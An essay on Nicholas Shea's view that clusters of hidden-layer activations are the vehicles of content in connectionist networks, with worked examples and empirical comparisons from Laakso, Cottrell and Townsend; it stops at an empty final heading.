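# Nicholas Shea on content and its vehicles in connectionist networks

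## Representation in connectionist networks before Shea's paper

A connectionist network, which most people now call an artificial neural network, is a computing system made of many simple, connected units. Psychologists and philosophers use such networks to model how a mind might recognise a letter, name a colour or recall a fact. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2007) argued that these networks can contain representations, and he asked other writers to say explicitly which internal states they take those representations to be. He proposed clusters, which are groups of activation patterns that lie close together. Shea (2003) had already set out the theory at greater length in his doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, where he also argued in detail against the view that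 most theorists then held.

### Units, weights and activation space

Every unit has an activation, a number that changes from input to input. Modellers arrange the units in layers. They code each input, such as a letter, as a row of numbers and set the activations of the input units to those numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The last layer gives the network's output, and any layer between the input and output layers is a hidden layer. Smolensky (1988), a leading theorist of connectionism, noted that hidden units "participate in representing neither the input nor the output", which is why it is hard to know what, if anything, they represent.

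A small network might have three input units and two hidden units, with some letter coded as 1, 0, 1. If the weights into the first hidden unit are 2, −1 and 0.5, and its bias is −0.5, the weighted sum including the bias is 2. A common S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns this into an activation of 0.88. If the second hidden unit has weights −1, 3 and 0 and no bias, its sum is −1 and its activation is 0.27. The two activations can be plotted in a square, with the first unit's on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. The letter is then the point (0.88, 0.27), and other letters have their own points. The square is the activation space of the hidden layer. A layer of eighty units has an eighty-dimensional space, which nobody can draw, but distances between its points can be measured in the same way.

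The weights start out random. In supervised training, the modeller repeatedly presents the inputs of a training set and compares each output with the right answer, and an algorithm (usually backpropagation) slightly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Training stops when the network gets most of the set right. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, distinguishes two places where one might look for information in the trained network: the weights, which hold whatever the network retains over the long term, and the activation patterns, which are transient.

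### Content and vehicle

When the word "vowel" is printed on a page, the shaped ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content. In a network, the content might be that the presented letter is a vowel, and the vehicle would be the internal state that carries that content. The designer of a digital computer decides what its vehicles are, for example by counting any voltage up to about 1.4 volts as a 0 and anything higher as a 1. Nobody decides this for a hidden layer. Its vehicles might be the activations of single units, exact patterns across the layer, or regions of activation space, and which of these a researcher chooses affects what contents they find.

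Philosophers had mostly neglected the question of what the vehicles of representation are in connectionist networks. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, O'Brien (1998) remarked that connectionism brought a new focus on vehicles, and that this had largely escaped notice. Shea similarly complained that theories of content in general take the vehicles as given and differ only over what the vehicles mean.

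### The charge of brute association

A sceptic may doubt that there is anything to interpret in a connectionist network. Shea calls this position "brute associationism". On this view, a network can fit its training data because it has so many adjustable weights, and there is nothing further to learn about how it does so. The sceptic grants that networks perform tasks that look cognitive, and can even grant that they prove a system could learn such tasks from scratch, but denies that a network's success explains how anyone or anything performs the task.

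Modellers already know exactly how a network works, in the sense that its weights and activation function fix its response to every possible input. Shea thinks this knowledge is no help. Two networks with the same architecture and training set usually end up with quite different weights, depending on their random starting values and the order of the training samples. A list of weights explains one network but leaves out whatever the two have in common that makes both succeed.

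Shea's own reply starts from generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training set. A system that had only memorised its training pairs would have no output for a new input, yet trained networks often produce the correct one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give a very small example in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to sort sixteen sentences into true and false. The training sentences included "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", which the network classified as true when they presented it.

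A sceptic can accept that result. Eight digits of the code stood for the animal and eight for the attribute, and both halves had appeared in true sentences during training, so the network may only have added up old associations. Generalisation alone therefore doesn't refute the sceptic, but it gives the sceptic's opponent a specific task, which is to find something inside the network that carries over from the old inputs to the new ones.

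### One unit, one content

Researchers usually looked for content in single units. Shea calls this the "microfeatural" assumption; a plainer name is the single-unit view. It is modelled on the output layer, where the modeller decides in advance which answer each unit stands for. Researchers collected the inputs that activated a hidden unit most strongly and took whatever those inputs had in common to be the unit's content. On this view, a pattern across the layer represents a blend of the units' contents. If the first hidden unit in the small network above stands for P and the second for Q, the point (0.88, 0.27) means a good deal of P and a little Q.

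All parties agreed that representations in these networks are distributed, meaning that each one involves the activations of a whole layer. The single-unit view adds that a distributed representation gets its content from the individual units' activations. Shea attributes this view to the philosopher Andy Clark, who wrote that the activation of a unit "signals a semantic fact (which is hard to describe)". He also attributes it to István Berkeley, who on Shea's account recommends in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* that single hidden units be interpreted as a matter of principle.

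Critics of connectionism read it the same way. Shea's later paper *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* reconstructs an argument from Jerry Fodor, the best known of those critics. Fodor asked what distributed representations are distributed over. He argued that if they are distributed over neurons, connectionism is only a claim about the hardware. If they are distributed over smaller representations, it is the old project of building complex concepts out of simple ones, which he thought had failed. Anyone who gives each unit its own content is committed to the second option.

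Shea's first objection is that the content of a hidden unit often turns into a list joined by "or", because the inputs that activate the unit share nothing that a person would have a word for. An extreme case occurs at the input layer of a colour-classification network built by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which Shea discusses. They measured the light that each colour sample reflected at twelve points of the spectrum, scaled each reading to a whole number between 0 and 255, and wrote it as eight binary digits with one unit per digit, which makes 96 units. The unit for the eights digit of a reading is on if the reading lies between 8 and 15, between 24 and 31, or in any of fourteen other separate ranges. Shea finds it very hard to see such a unit as representing anything at all, even though one could call that list of ranges its content, because the digit makes sense only as part of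 the eight-digit number.

The contents are also unstable. If the content of every pattern combines the contents of individual units, then adding a unit to the layer or reinterpreting an existing one changes the content of every pattern. Fodor and Ernest Lepore made a version of this objection to the philosopher Paul Churchland. Networks trained on the same task also seldom have matching units, for the same reason that they seldom have matching weights. So the contents that the view assigns to one network rarely occur in another, and they don't help explain why both succeed. Shea adds that he cannot see how these contents would explain generalisation.

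His sharpest objection is that an untrained network would also count as having content. The weights 2, −1 and 0.5 in the example above could have been chosen at random. Some inputs would still activate the first hidden unit more than others do, and a researcher could still list them and call the list the unit's content. Shea treats this as a *reductio*, since there is "no reason at all" to think that the states of such a system have content. The later paper distinguishes representation from correlational information. A state carries correlational information about a property if the state's occurrence changes the probability that the property is present. Such information is everywhere; a wet pavement, for example, carries information about rain. Representation requires something more, though philosophers disagree about what.

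### Networks without beliefs

The odd contents of networks could seem to support eliminativism, the claim that beliefs, desires and the other states of everyday psychology do not exist, just as witches and phlogiston do not. If the brain is a connectionist network, and the contents in a network look nothing like "the train is late", one may suspect that nobody ever believes that the train is late. Shea traces this suspicion to the single-unit view.

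Ramsey and colleagues gave the best-known argument of this kind, and oddness of content is only part of it. They argued that if a certain family of connectionist models is right about human memory, then there are no beliefs. To belong to this family, a model must have hidden units with "no comfortable symbolic interpretation". But the conclusion also depends on a set of assumptions that they call propositional modularity. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings, and each belief may or may not have an effect on a given occasion. For example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying. When he does, everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which belief he drew the conclusion from.

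Ramsey and colleagues found no such fact in their sentence-sorting network. Many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each weight affects the answers to many sentences. They trained another network on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout, and no part of the new one was the added belief. Networks that store "Dogs have fur" also had nothing in common that a connectionist could describe, and Ramsey and colleagues called the class of such networks "a chaotically disjunctive set".

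They also considered identifying beliefs with activation patterns in the hidden layer. The belief that dogs have fur would then be the point (21, 75, 73, 12) in a four-dimensional activation space, which is their network's response to "Dogs have fur". They objected that people keep beliefs for years, most of them unused at any given moment, whereas a network has one activation pattern at a time and only while it has an input. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but nobody can separate one such disposition from the others and claim that it alone was causally active.

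This limits what a better account of vehicles could achieve against them. Shea expects that hidden layers will mostly represent fairly familiar properties once we stop interpreting them unit by unit, though he grants that this needs checking across many networks. If he is right, the contents are no longer strange, but the demand for lasting beliefs that act separately is still unmet. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden, discrete code for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument, and they left it to their critics to find one. The argument also has a gap unrelated to vehicles. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, observes that quantum physics does not vindicate tables and chairs either, yet nobody concludes that they don't exist.

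### What a defender of single units could answer

The single-unit view is more defensible than Shea's list of objections suggests. A content that English can express only as a long disjunction may be a real property for which English has no word, and Clark's remark about facts that are hard to describe allows for this. The early stages of processing need not use everyday categories. A defender might also answer the instability objection by saying that a network with an extra unit is a different network, whose patterns have similar but somewhat different contents.

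Defenders of the view that a unit represents whatever activates it can answer the objection from untrained networks by requiring that training gave the unit its sensitivity, or that later layers use it, before the unit counts as representing anything. Units with random weights then represent nothing. But this means that activating a unit is no longer enough to make something its content, which removes the rationale for interpreting units one by one.

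Some evidence also supports the defender. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* reports that in networks with a particular type of activation function, the responses of hidden units often show regularities, some of which have a straightforward local interpretation. It also warns that the network does not combine these local features the way symbols combine. Shea allows that clusters sometimes line up roughly with single units, and he uses this to explain why researchers learned something by deleting units one at a time and watching what went wrong. Whether single units mean anything is therefore partly an empirical question about each network. The defender still lacks an account of what separately trained networks share and why they get new cases right.

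### Four requirements on a vehicle

Those two gaps set the terms of Shea's search. Before assigning any contents, he asks what vehicles would have to be like if contents are to explain how a network works. A good candidate, he says, should do four things:

1. abstract away from particular activation patterns and particular weights;
2. capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task;
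3. apply also to other networks trained on the same problem;
4. form part of an explanation of why the network generalises.

The demands for abstraction and for mechanism are in tension. A full table of weights describes the mechanism perfectly but without any abstraction. Assigning contents on the basis of the network's inputs and outputs alone leaves out the mechanism, and Shea thinks that many incompatible interpretations would fit the same behaviour. He wants something in between. He deliberately does not require that vehicles combine as words do in sentences, a condition that admirers of classical computing would have put first, because it might rule out connectionist representation before the inquiry began.

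Generalisation differs from the other three items on the list, which concern only the network. Whether an answer to a new input is correct also depends on what that input stands for, so a description of internal states can't explain generalisation on its own. A network may also have no state that satisfies all four conditions. Two networks could reach the same answers in entirely different ways, and would then have no vehicle in common. Shea hypothesises that training tends to produce a shared vehicle, and that it appears as clusters of points in activation space.

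## Clusters of activation as the carriers of content

### Finding the clusters

Clusters, as Shea understands them, are a product of training, so the search for them starts with a network that has finished learning. In the thesis, Shea sets out the procedure for the simplest case, a network that sorts inputs into classes and has no feedback connections:

1. Train the network until it classifies most of the training set correctly.
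2. Freeze the weights.
3. Present every training sample again and record the activations of the hidden layer.
4. Discard the samples that the network still gets wrong, and plot each of the others as a point in activation space.
5. Measure the distance between every pair of points.
6. Group together points that lie close to every other member of their group and far from the rest.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and classifies four samples correctly. Two of the samples produce hidden activations of (0.9, 0.8) and (0.85, 0.9), and the other two produce (0.1, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.1). The points within each pair are √(0.05² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.11 apart, while points from different pairs are at least √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 apart, so any sensible clustering method would put each pair in its own cluster.

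Real hidden layers are less tidy. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. To analyse it, they paired each sample with its nearest neighbour, then paired the pairs, and continued until they had a single tree. The hard "c" and "k" sounds ended up together, and the broadest division in the tree was between vowels and consonants. But a tree has groups at every level, so somebody has to decide where to cut it into clusters. Shea accepts that there are several methods for this and that clusters may have vague boundaries. He needs only a notion of closeness relative to the overall spread of points in that layer.

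The clusters also depend on which samples the researcher presents. Townsend fed up to 100,000 random inputs to a trained colour network with two hidden units, and the resulting points covered the whole activation space, though more thickly near the edges. The weights alone don't determine where the clusters are. Shea grants that the samples help to pick out the regions that matter, but points out that one can then describe those regions purely in terms of activations. On his account, a network has no vehicles before training, which he counts as an advantage over the single-unit view.

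The thesis contains two versions of the proposal. In the modest version, the basic vehicle is the pattern at the centre of a cluster, such as (0.875, 0.85) in the example, and other patterns get their content as combinations of these centres. In the radical version, all the patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as a range of voltages all count as a 0 in a digital computer. Shea thinks either version supports his argument. Townsend reads the 2007 paper as holding that all points in a cluster have the same content, which fits the radical version.

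### Why closeness should matter

A network might organise its activations in some way that people find harder to see, so the visibility of clusters is not enough to show that they carry content. Shea argues that closeness has a causal role. The next layer receives the hidden activations multiplied by fixed weights, so two nearby points are nearly identical inputs to the same calculation. With particular weights, a network can also bring distant points together, and at some stage it has to, because inputs that need the same answer often start out scattered. But only closeness, he says, secures similar treatment "whatever the pattern of weights". A hidden layer can therefore make progress towards the right outputs by moving points that need the same answer closer together.

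A small example shows where this argument is weak. Suppose the next layer has one unit, with weights of 1 and −1 from the two hidden units and no bias. The points (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) are more than 1.1 apart, but both give a sum of 0, so the unit responds to them in the same way. Shea allows for cases like this. A second unit with weights of 1 and 1 would tell the points apart, since its sums would be 1.8 and 0.2. But if the first unit is the only one, a cluster analysis could identify two vehicles even though the rest of the network uses both in the same way.

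The opposite case, in which close points are treated differently, is worse for Shea. If the weights are changed to 20 and −20, the points (0.52, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.52), which are less than 0.03 apart, give sums of 0.4 and −0.4. The S-shaped activation function turns these into 0.60 and 0.40, so if an activation above one half means "yes", the two points get opposite answers. In general, the sums for two points can differ by as much as the distance between the points multiplied by the length of the weight vector, which is about 28 here. For any two distinct points, however close, some set of weights will separate them. Whether close points are treated similarly therefore depends on the weights, so "whatever the pattern of weights" is too strong.

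Shea notices this problem later in the same chapter and suggests a refinement that he calls "processing topography analysis", which judges distances in the hidden layer by the difference they make to the next layer. The researcher measures how much a small step from each point in the space changes the next layer's response, and sets a threshold for a large change. The places where the change is large form boundaries, and the researcher adjusts the threshold until these divide the space into roughly as many regions as there were clusters. The researcher can then consider splitting clusters that straddle a boundary and merging clusters that lie in the same region.

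This deals with the second example. With weights of 20 and −20, the response changes most sharply across the diagonal where the two activations are equal, and the two points lie on opposite sides of it. A step of the same size from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12) barely changes the unit's activation, which is above 0.99 at both ends.

This refinement helps less when the response changes gradually everywhere. With weights of 1 and −1 there is no sharp boundary, yet the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) still produce activations of 0.73 and 0.27. The method considers only small steps, but many small steps can add up to a large difference. Shea also wants the researcher to consider the likely contents of the clusters before merging or splitting them, so that the final contents are simple. This is hard to reconcile with his plan to identify vehicles first and interpret them afterwards. He offers the refinement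 tentatively and says that the basic proposal would still stand if it failed. But that proposal is an empirical claim about where points tend to fall in trained networks, and a network's architecture does not guarantee that it is true.

### Points or regions

Townsend raises a different objection and credits it to Jon Opie, who supervised the thesis and defends a rival theory. A network transforms activation patterns, not regions. Each input produces one point, and only that point affects what the network does next. If a cluster's content is meant to have effects, and not just to help people explain the network, then Shea seems to have given content to something that has no effects. Townsend suggests treating every point in the cluster as a vehicle with the same content, but adds that this is not how Shea puts it.

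In his thesis, Shea answers by appealing to levels of description. We can say that a pattern in the hidden layer caused a pattern in the output layer, or that the sample activated a certain cluster, which activated a certain output. The second description leaves out the exact activations and so covers many cases at once. Competing causal descriptions like these arise wherever a special science describes something that physics also describes, and also for human thoughts and neurons, so Shea concludes that they pose no special difficulty for clusters. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why clusters are better candidates for causes than arbitrary groupings of patterns.

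The philosopher Zoe Drayson gives part of the explanation in *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*. A realizer is the physical state that fills a certain role on a given occasion. Two realizers belong to the same vehicle if they share the property that the system's mechanisms respond to. Drayson quotes Shea's 2007 paper, where he describes such states as "different realisations of the same vehicle of content". On this reading, the points are realizers and the cluster is the type they belong to. Nothing has to transform the region itself, just as a vending machine can accept a type of coin by handling particular coins.

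The distinction creates a difficulty, as another of Drayson's examples shows. The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed that people are more likely to report seeing a face when more face representations are active in a certain area of the cortex. Drayson replies that these are separate vehicles only if some process responds differently to each of them; otherwise they are many realisers of one vehicle. By the same test, two points in a cluster realise one vehicle only if later layers do not distinguish them in any way that matters. With weights of 20 and −20, later layers do distinguish (0.52, 0.50) from (0.50, 0.52) in a way that matters, so these points do not realise one vehicle, even though they are close together. The answer to Opie is therefore no stronger than the argument from closeness. Shea accommodates such cases by allowing more than one level of vehicle, with a finer level for differences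 inside a cluster that affect later processing. This is a sensible concession, though it means that clusters are less like the 0s and 1s of a digital computer than the radical version suggests.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

If a vehicle is not tied to particular activations, two networks that differ throughout might still share one. It was already disputed whether they could also share contents. Churchland's "state space semantics" was originally a form of the single-unit view. It treated a colour, for instance, as a point in a space whose axes stood for bands of wavelength. Fodor and Lepore asked what would make an axis in one network the same as an axis in another. If the answer is that both stand for the same property, the theory presupposes the sameness of content it was meant to explain. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote Fodor and Lepore's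 complaint that this is "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

Churchland revised the theory in 1998 so that a point's content depended on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to the outside world. Fodor and Lepore still objected that if the axes have meanings at all, an added hidden unit adds a dimension of meaning. A space for what is wet and drinkable, for example, does not have the same contents as a space for what is wet, drinkable and H₂O. They concluded that networks with different numbers of hidden units could never share contents.

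Churchland's revision drew on the colour networks of Laakso and Cottrell, who had found a way to compare hidden layers without interpreting their axes. For each network, they measured the distance between every pair of points, which gives 196,251 distances for 627 colour samples. They then correlated one network's list of distances with another's. A correlation of 1 means the two arrangements have the same shape, whatever their size, orientation or number of axes, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated.

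The networks learned to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, all of them had three hidden units, and Laakso and Cottrell varied the input code. The first code was the 96-unit binary code that Shea criticises. The second gave the same twelve light readings as decimals, and the third spread each reading over five units as a bump. The fourth contained only the three digits of each sample's number in the list, which carried some information about colour because the list was in colour order. Correlations between networks with the same code were above 0.87. Correlations across the first three codes were above 0.8, and those with the fourth were somewhat lower.

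In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with one to ten hidden units, but used only two codes, the decimal one and a version of the numbered one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. From three units up, networks with the same code had an average correlation of 0.934. Their correlations with the input patterns were only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the inputs. Networks with different codes had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that the number of hidden units makes little difference, but weaker evidence that the input code makes little difference, and the decimal and bump codes were almost perfectly correlated before training began.

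Shea uses these results against Fodor and Lepore. In their objection, they assume that each hidden unit contributes a dimension of meaning, which is the single-unit view. If clusters carry the content, a new unit adds an axis to the space but need not add a cluster. The four-sample network above could gain a third hidden unit and still put the same samples into the same two groups. Fodor and Lepore also argued that nobody can speak of similar contents without saying what identical contents would be. Shea agrees but thinks he can meet this requirement. On his account, two clusters have the same content if his rule for assigning content, which is based on the samples in each cluster, gives the same result for both.

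Shea argues that a high score on the distance test is enough for shared content if both networks form clusters and both learned to give the same outputs to the same samples. He does not regard the test as a definition of shared content, because networks can share content without a high score. For example, one network might place its yellow cluster near red while another places it near blue. The clusters would have the same members and contents, but the score could be low. Two networks might also share some clusters and not others.

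Townsend found something close to this in networks that learned to name the person in a photograph. For each of two sets of photographs, Townsend trained 105 networks with between 5 and 25 hidden units. Their average correlations on the distance test were 0.83 and 0.74. When Townsend averaged the points for each person and compared only the arrangement of these averages, the correlation fell to 0.07 for both sets. The networks grouped the photographs in similar ways, but there was hardly any similarity in which people's clusters were close together. So a high score on the distance test does not show that the clusters have the same spatial arrangement, as Shea supposed it did. This result suits his view of content, because the networks were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on photographs withheld from training, and the smaller ones achieved this accuracy with no common arrangement.

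### Whether the arrangement of clusters matters

The rival theory that Opie developed with Gerard O'Brien makes the arrangement essential. They hold that patterns represent by structural resemblance, as a map does. If A is nearer to B than to C on a map, the same is true of the cities, even though the points do not look like cities. In a network, distances between activation patterns would mirror similarities and differences between the things represented, and the patterns would have their contents because of this match.

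Townsend tested the idea on 660 colour networks, using two sets of colour samples, the 627 that Laakso and Cottrell used and a set of 1,269 with finer light readings. Some networks learned to classify hue, others lightness and others saturation, and they had up to 25 hidden units. Some with only two hidden units learned to classify hue, so the failures of two-unit networks in the earlier experiment were probably due to training. Townsend compared each network with every other in its group, and compared the average point for each category with the standard ordering of colours, in which hues lie at equal intervals around a circle and degrees of lightness or saturation lie along a line.

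| Average correlation (smaller / larger sample set) | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between networks, all points | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| Between networks, category averages | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Between networks, points within a category | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.48 | 0.81 / 0.77 |
| Category averages with the ordering of colours | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.97 |

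Networks that learned different tasks from the same samples had much lower correlations, from 0.07 to 0.57, so the arrangement depends on the task as well as on the light readings. Townsend concludes that the results support O'Brien and Opie and contradict Shea's claim that relations between clusters are unimportant.

These results are compatible with Shea's claim that a cluster's relations to other clusters do not determine what it represents, since those relations can be very regular without determining content. Refuting the claim would require showing that the arrangement of clusters fixes their contents, or at least that the network uses the arrangement. Townsend acknowledges that the colour networks do not explicitly use the relations between categories. Their output units only have to keep the categories apart. Some of the order may also come from the inputs, since the category averages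 of the light readings already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with those in the hidden layer.

The study exposes a gap in Shea's theory, which doesn't explain why the hue clusters form something like a colour circle. Shea's thesis treats the arrangement of clusters as another way to compare networks, but one that is separate from their contents. The study also poses a problem for the radical version of the proposal. Points within a category kept some of the same order from one network to the next, and a description that treats all of them as the same vehicle leaves that order out. This is less of a problem for the modest version, in which a pattern's content can vary with its position.

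The colour networks raise a more practical difficulty for the clustering procedure. Townsend plotted several with two or three hidden units and found the points crowded into the corners and along the edges of the space, with little room between some neighbouring colours. The illustration in Shea's 2007 paper, by contrast, has two well-separated clouds. Townsend also computed the averages from the known colour categories rather than from groups found by distance. The study therefore does not show whether Shea's procedure, which may not use the categories to draw the groups, would have found the same groups.

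## What a cluster represents, and the argument from new cases

Even if every trained network had tidy clusters, this would show only that hidden layers sort their inputs, not that the clusters represent anything. In his 2007 paper, Shea uses his proposal about vehicles to argue that networks contain representations. The thesis sets out such an argument step by step, starting from generalisation.

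### From correct answers to content

When a trained network responds correctly to new inputs, its hidden activations often fall into clusters that the training samples had already formed. Each new activation pattern differs from all the old ones, but at the level of clusters the network processes the new input in the same way as some of the training inputs.

This explains why the network gives the answer it does, but not why the answer is right. Shea thinks networks generalise too often for their success to plausibly be luck. He infers that the new input shares a property with the training samples in its cluster, that this property matters to the task, and that the network uses the cluster to keep track of it. He says that explaining success this way treats the cluster as representing the property.

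He does not claim that every network works like this. The explanation holds only under four conditions:

1. The network correctly classifies some inputs whose codes differ from those in the training set.
2. These inputs fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training samples.
3. They do so because the things that the codes stand for share a property with the training samples.
4. That property is relevant to the classification task.

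Shea cites several modelling studies in which new inputs fell into existing clusters, and others in which a hidden layer failed to form clusters and the network failed to generalise. He also cites a procedure that Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky called skeletonization. They deleted the hidden units that contributed least to a trained network's performance and retrained the rest, after which the network generalised better. Shea attributes the improvement to the procedure encouraging clusters to form. This is a conjecture, because the improvement could also come from the smaller hidden layer having less capacity to memorise its training set.

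A well-known story illustrates the fourth condition. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute reportedly trained a network to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did well on the first batch and failed badly on a second. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. Nobody published the work, so the story is an anecdote and not evidence. Townsend does make the general point that networks can learn correlations that exist only because the training sample was small or biased.

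Suppose the researchers had held back one of the morning photographs. The network would probably have classified it correctly, and its point would have joined an existing cluster because of a property the photographs shared, the morning light. The first three conditions would hold, but the fourth would fail because morning light neither causes a tank to be present nor is part of what makes something a tank. On Shea's theory, the cluster therefore has no content, even though the light explains the correct answer and many people would say that the network represented the light.

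### The content rule

The four conditions determine when clusters have content, and a separate rule determines what the content is. An active cluster represents that the presented sample has a certain property. To find the property, a researcher looks for one that all the training samples in the cluster share and that sets them apart from the samples in the layer's other clusters. The property must also be causally or constitutively relevant to whether a sample has the properties that the outputs represent. For example, being a vowel is constitutively relevant to being the sound "ee" because it is part of what that sound is.

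The property a cluster represents must be common to its samples because the network treats them alike, and distinctive because the network treats different clusters differently. It must also be relevant because the content is supposed to explain how the hidden layer helps the network reach the right output.

NETtalk's inputs were letters in their written context, and its outputs were phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one spoken word from another. The main division in the hidden layer separated the letters that stood for vowel sounds from those that did not. This distinction is also relevant to the task, since classifying a letter as a vowel or a consonant leaves far fewer possible phonemes for it. So one cluster represents that the presented letter is a vowel, and the other that it is a consonant.

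Shea emphasises that the outputs did not mark this distinction, since he describes each output unit as standing for one phoneme. In Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network, however, the output units stood for features of articulation such as voicing and vowel height, and a phoneme was a pattern across several units. The outputs for different vowels therefore already resembled one another, which makes the hidden layer's distinction less surprising than Shea suggests. The content rule gives the same result on either description. Shea cites NETtalk for its clusters and for its success with new inputs, but he cites other networks as cases where new inputs fall into old clusters, so NETtalk illustrates the rule better than it supports the argument.

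Jeffrey Elman's word-prediction network formed a richer set of categories. It received sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word, with a copy of its previous hidden activations as an extra input. The inputs were just binary codes for words, but cluster analysis showed that the hidden layer had separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals. By Shea's rule, a cluster might represent that the current word is a noun, which is relevant to the prediction because the words that tend to follow nouns differ from those that tend to follow verbs. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman trained a similar network on sentences with relative clauses and found that its hidden activations also encoded grammatical relations.

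### How a cluster can be wrong

A state that represents something can misrepresent it. The letter "y" stands for a consonant in "yes" and a vowel in "myth". Suppose NETtalk receives "myth" for the first time and the "y" produces a point in the consonant cluster. The cluster then misrepresents the letter as a consonant, and the output will probably be wrong too.

The network can make a mistake in its hidden layer or its output without making one in both. It might correctly place the "a" of "many" among the vowels and then give it the sound it has in "man". Or it might put the "y" of "myth" among the consonants and still happen to produce the right sound. Shea accepts that his theory can't explain a lucky success of that kind.

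Under this rule, a cluster can't misrepresent any of the samples that define it, because the property it represents has to be common to all of them. If a single vowel fell in the consonant cluster during training and still led to the right output, the samples would no longer all be consonants, and the researcher would have to find a weaker property they shared or conclude that there was none. A rule that allowed a few exceptions would fit real networks better, but Shea would then have to say how many.

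### Statistics instead of content

Shea argues that input codes alone can't explain a network's success on new inputs, because the new codes differ from the old ones. That difference doesn't show this, since different codes can have a lot in common. A new input may fall into an old cluster because its code statistically resembles the codes of the samples there. If so, content may seem to have nothing left to explain.

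Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, gives this worry some empirical support. He discusses work by Finch and Chater, who obtained groupings like Elman's without a network. They took a large body of text from electronic discussion groups, counted how often various other words appeared one or two places before or after each common word, and grouped the common words with similar counts. The groups corresponded closely to familiar syntactic and semantic categories, in some cases better than Elman's did. Thornton concluded that analyses like Elman's "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question", but rather about the statistics of the text on which the networks trained.

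That conclusion is too strong. The statistics were in the text before training, when the network could not yet predict anything, and the cluster analysis is evidence that the network learned to use them. Finch and Chater themselves concluded that networks like Elman's successfully sample these statistics, which is a claim about the networks. Their result also helps Shea, who needs the samples to share a real property, because no network could track a property that made no difference to its inputs. Thornton also acknowledges that the work covers only one domain, language, and one type of network.

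The objection is stronger against the particular contents that Shea assigns. The words in one of Elman's clusters are all animate nouns, but they also all occur next to certain other words. Both properties are common to the cluster and distinctive of it, and the second is more directly relevant to predicting the next word. Elman's network received only words, so the more modest content, about neighbouring words, seems more plausible. NETtalk raises a similar question, because a cluster that seems to track vowel sounds might instead track the codes for "a", "e", "i", "o" and "u". Words like "myth" would help to decide between these, since they contain a vowel sound but none of those letters.

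A sceptic can also accept that vowels figure in the explanation of the network's success, but deny that the cluster represents them. On this view, letters that stand for vowels tend to produce points in one region, and points in that region tend to lead to vowel sounds. This explanation requires only correlational information. Shea's argument therefore needs the further premise that a state represents a property if it tracks that property and the tracking explains why the system succeeds. The possibility of error gives some support to this premise, because it seems natural to say that the network got the "y" of "myth" wrong, and a correlation can be weak but not false.

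### Excluding contrived properties

Any group of samples has endless properties in common, most of them absurd. Shea imagines one cluster of red samples and another of blue samples. Someone could suggest that the first represents "red or blue or green or yellow" and the second "red or blue or green or purple". These suggestions seem to fail the test of distinctiveness, since every blue sample also has the first property. "Red or made of cheese" is harder to exclude because, if the samples are pieces of coloured card, everything in the first cluster has this property and nothing in the second does.

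Shea's relevance requirement excludes such cases. A property like "red or made of cheese" does not figure in causal laws, or in laws about what things consist of, so it can't be relevant to any output. This assumes that some properties are natural and others are not. Shea does not defend the assumption, but he points out that it is needed well beyond theories of content. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" seems fit for predicting the colour of the next one. Shea thinks Ruth Millikan's theory of natural properties would serve. She holds that what we learn about one cat applies to others because cats share a line of descent, and what we learn about one sample of a chemical element applies to others because all samples share an inner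 nature.

This is a strong assumption for a theory whose examples include vowels and nouns, neither of which obviously appears in a law of nature. Shea also gives a weaker version of the requirement, that a property be suitable for causal or constitutive explanations, and his examples probably depend on it.

The restriction also weakens his case against the single-unit view. He objected that the content of a single unit is often a long disjunction. If he can exclude disjunctions when he interprets clusters, a defender of single units can exclude them too, and say that many units have no content. Clusters are better candidates for vehicles of content only if the samples in a cluster share a natural property more often than the samples that activate a unit do. Researchers would have to check this in many networks.

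### Borrowed content and missing subjects

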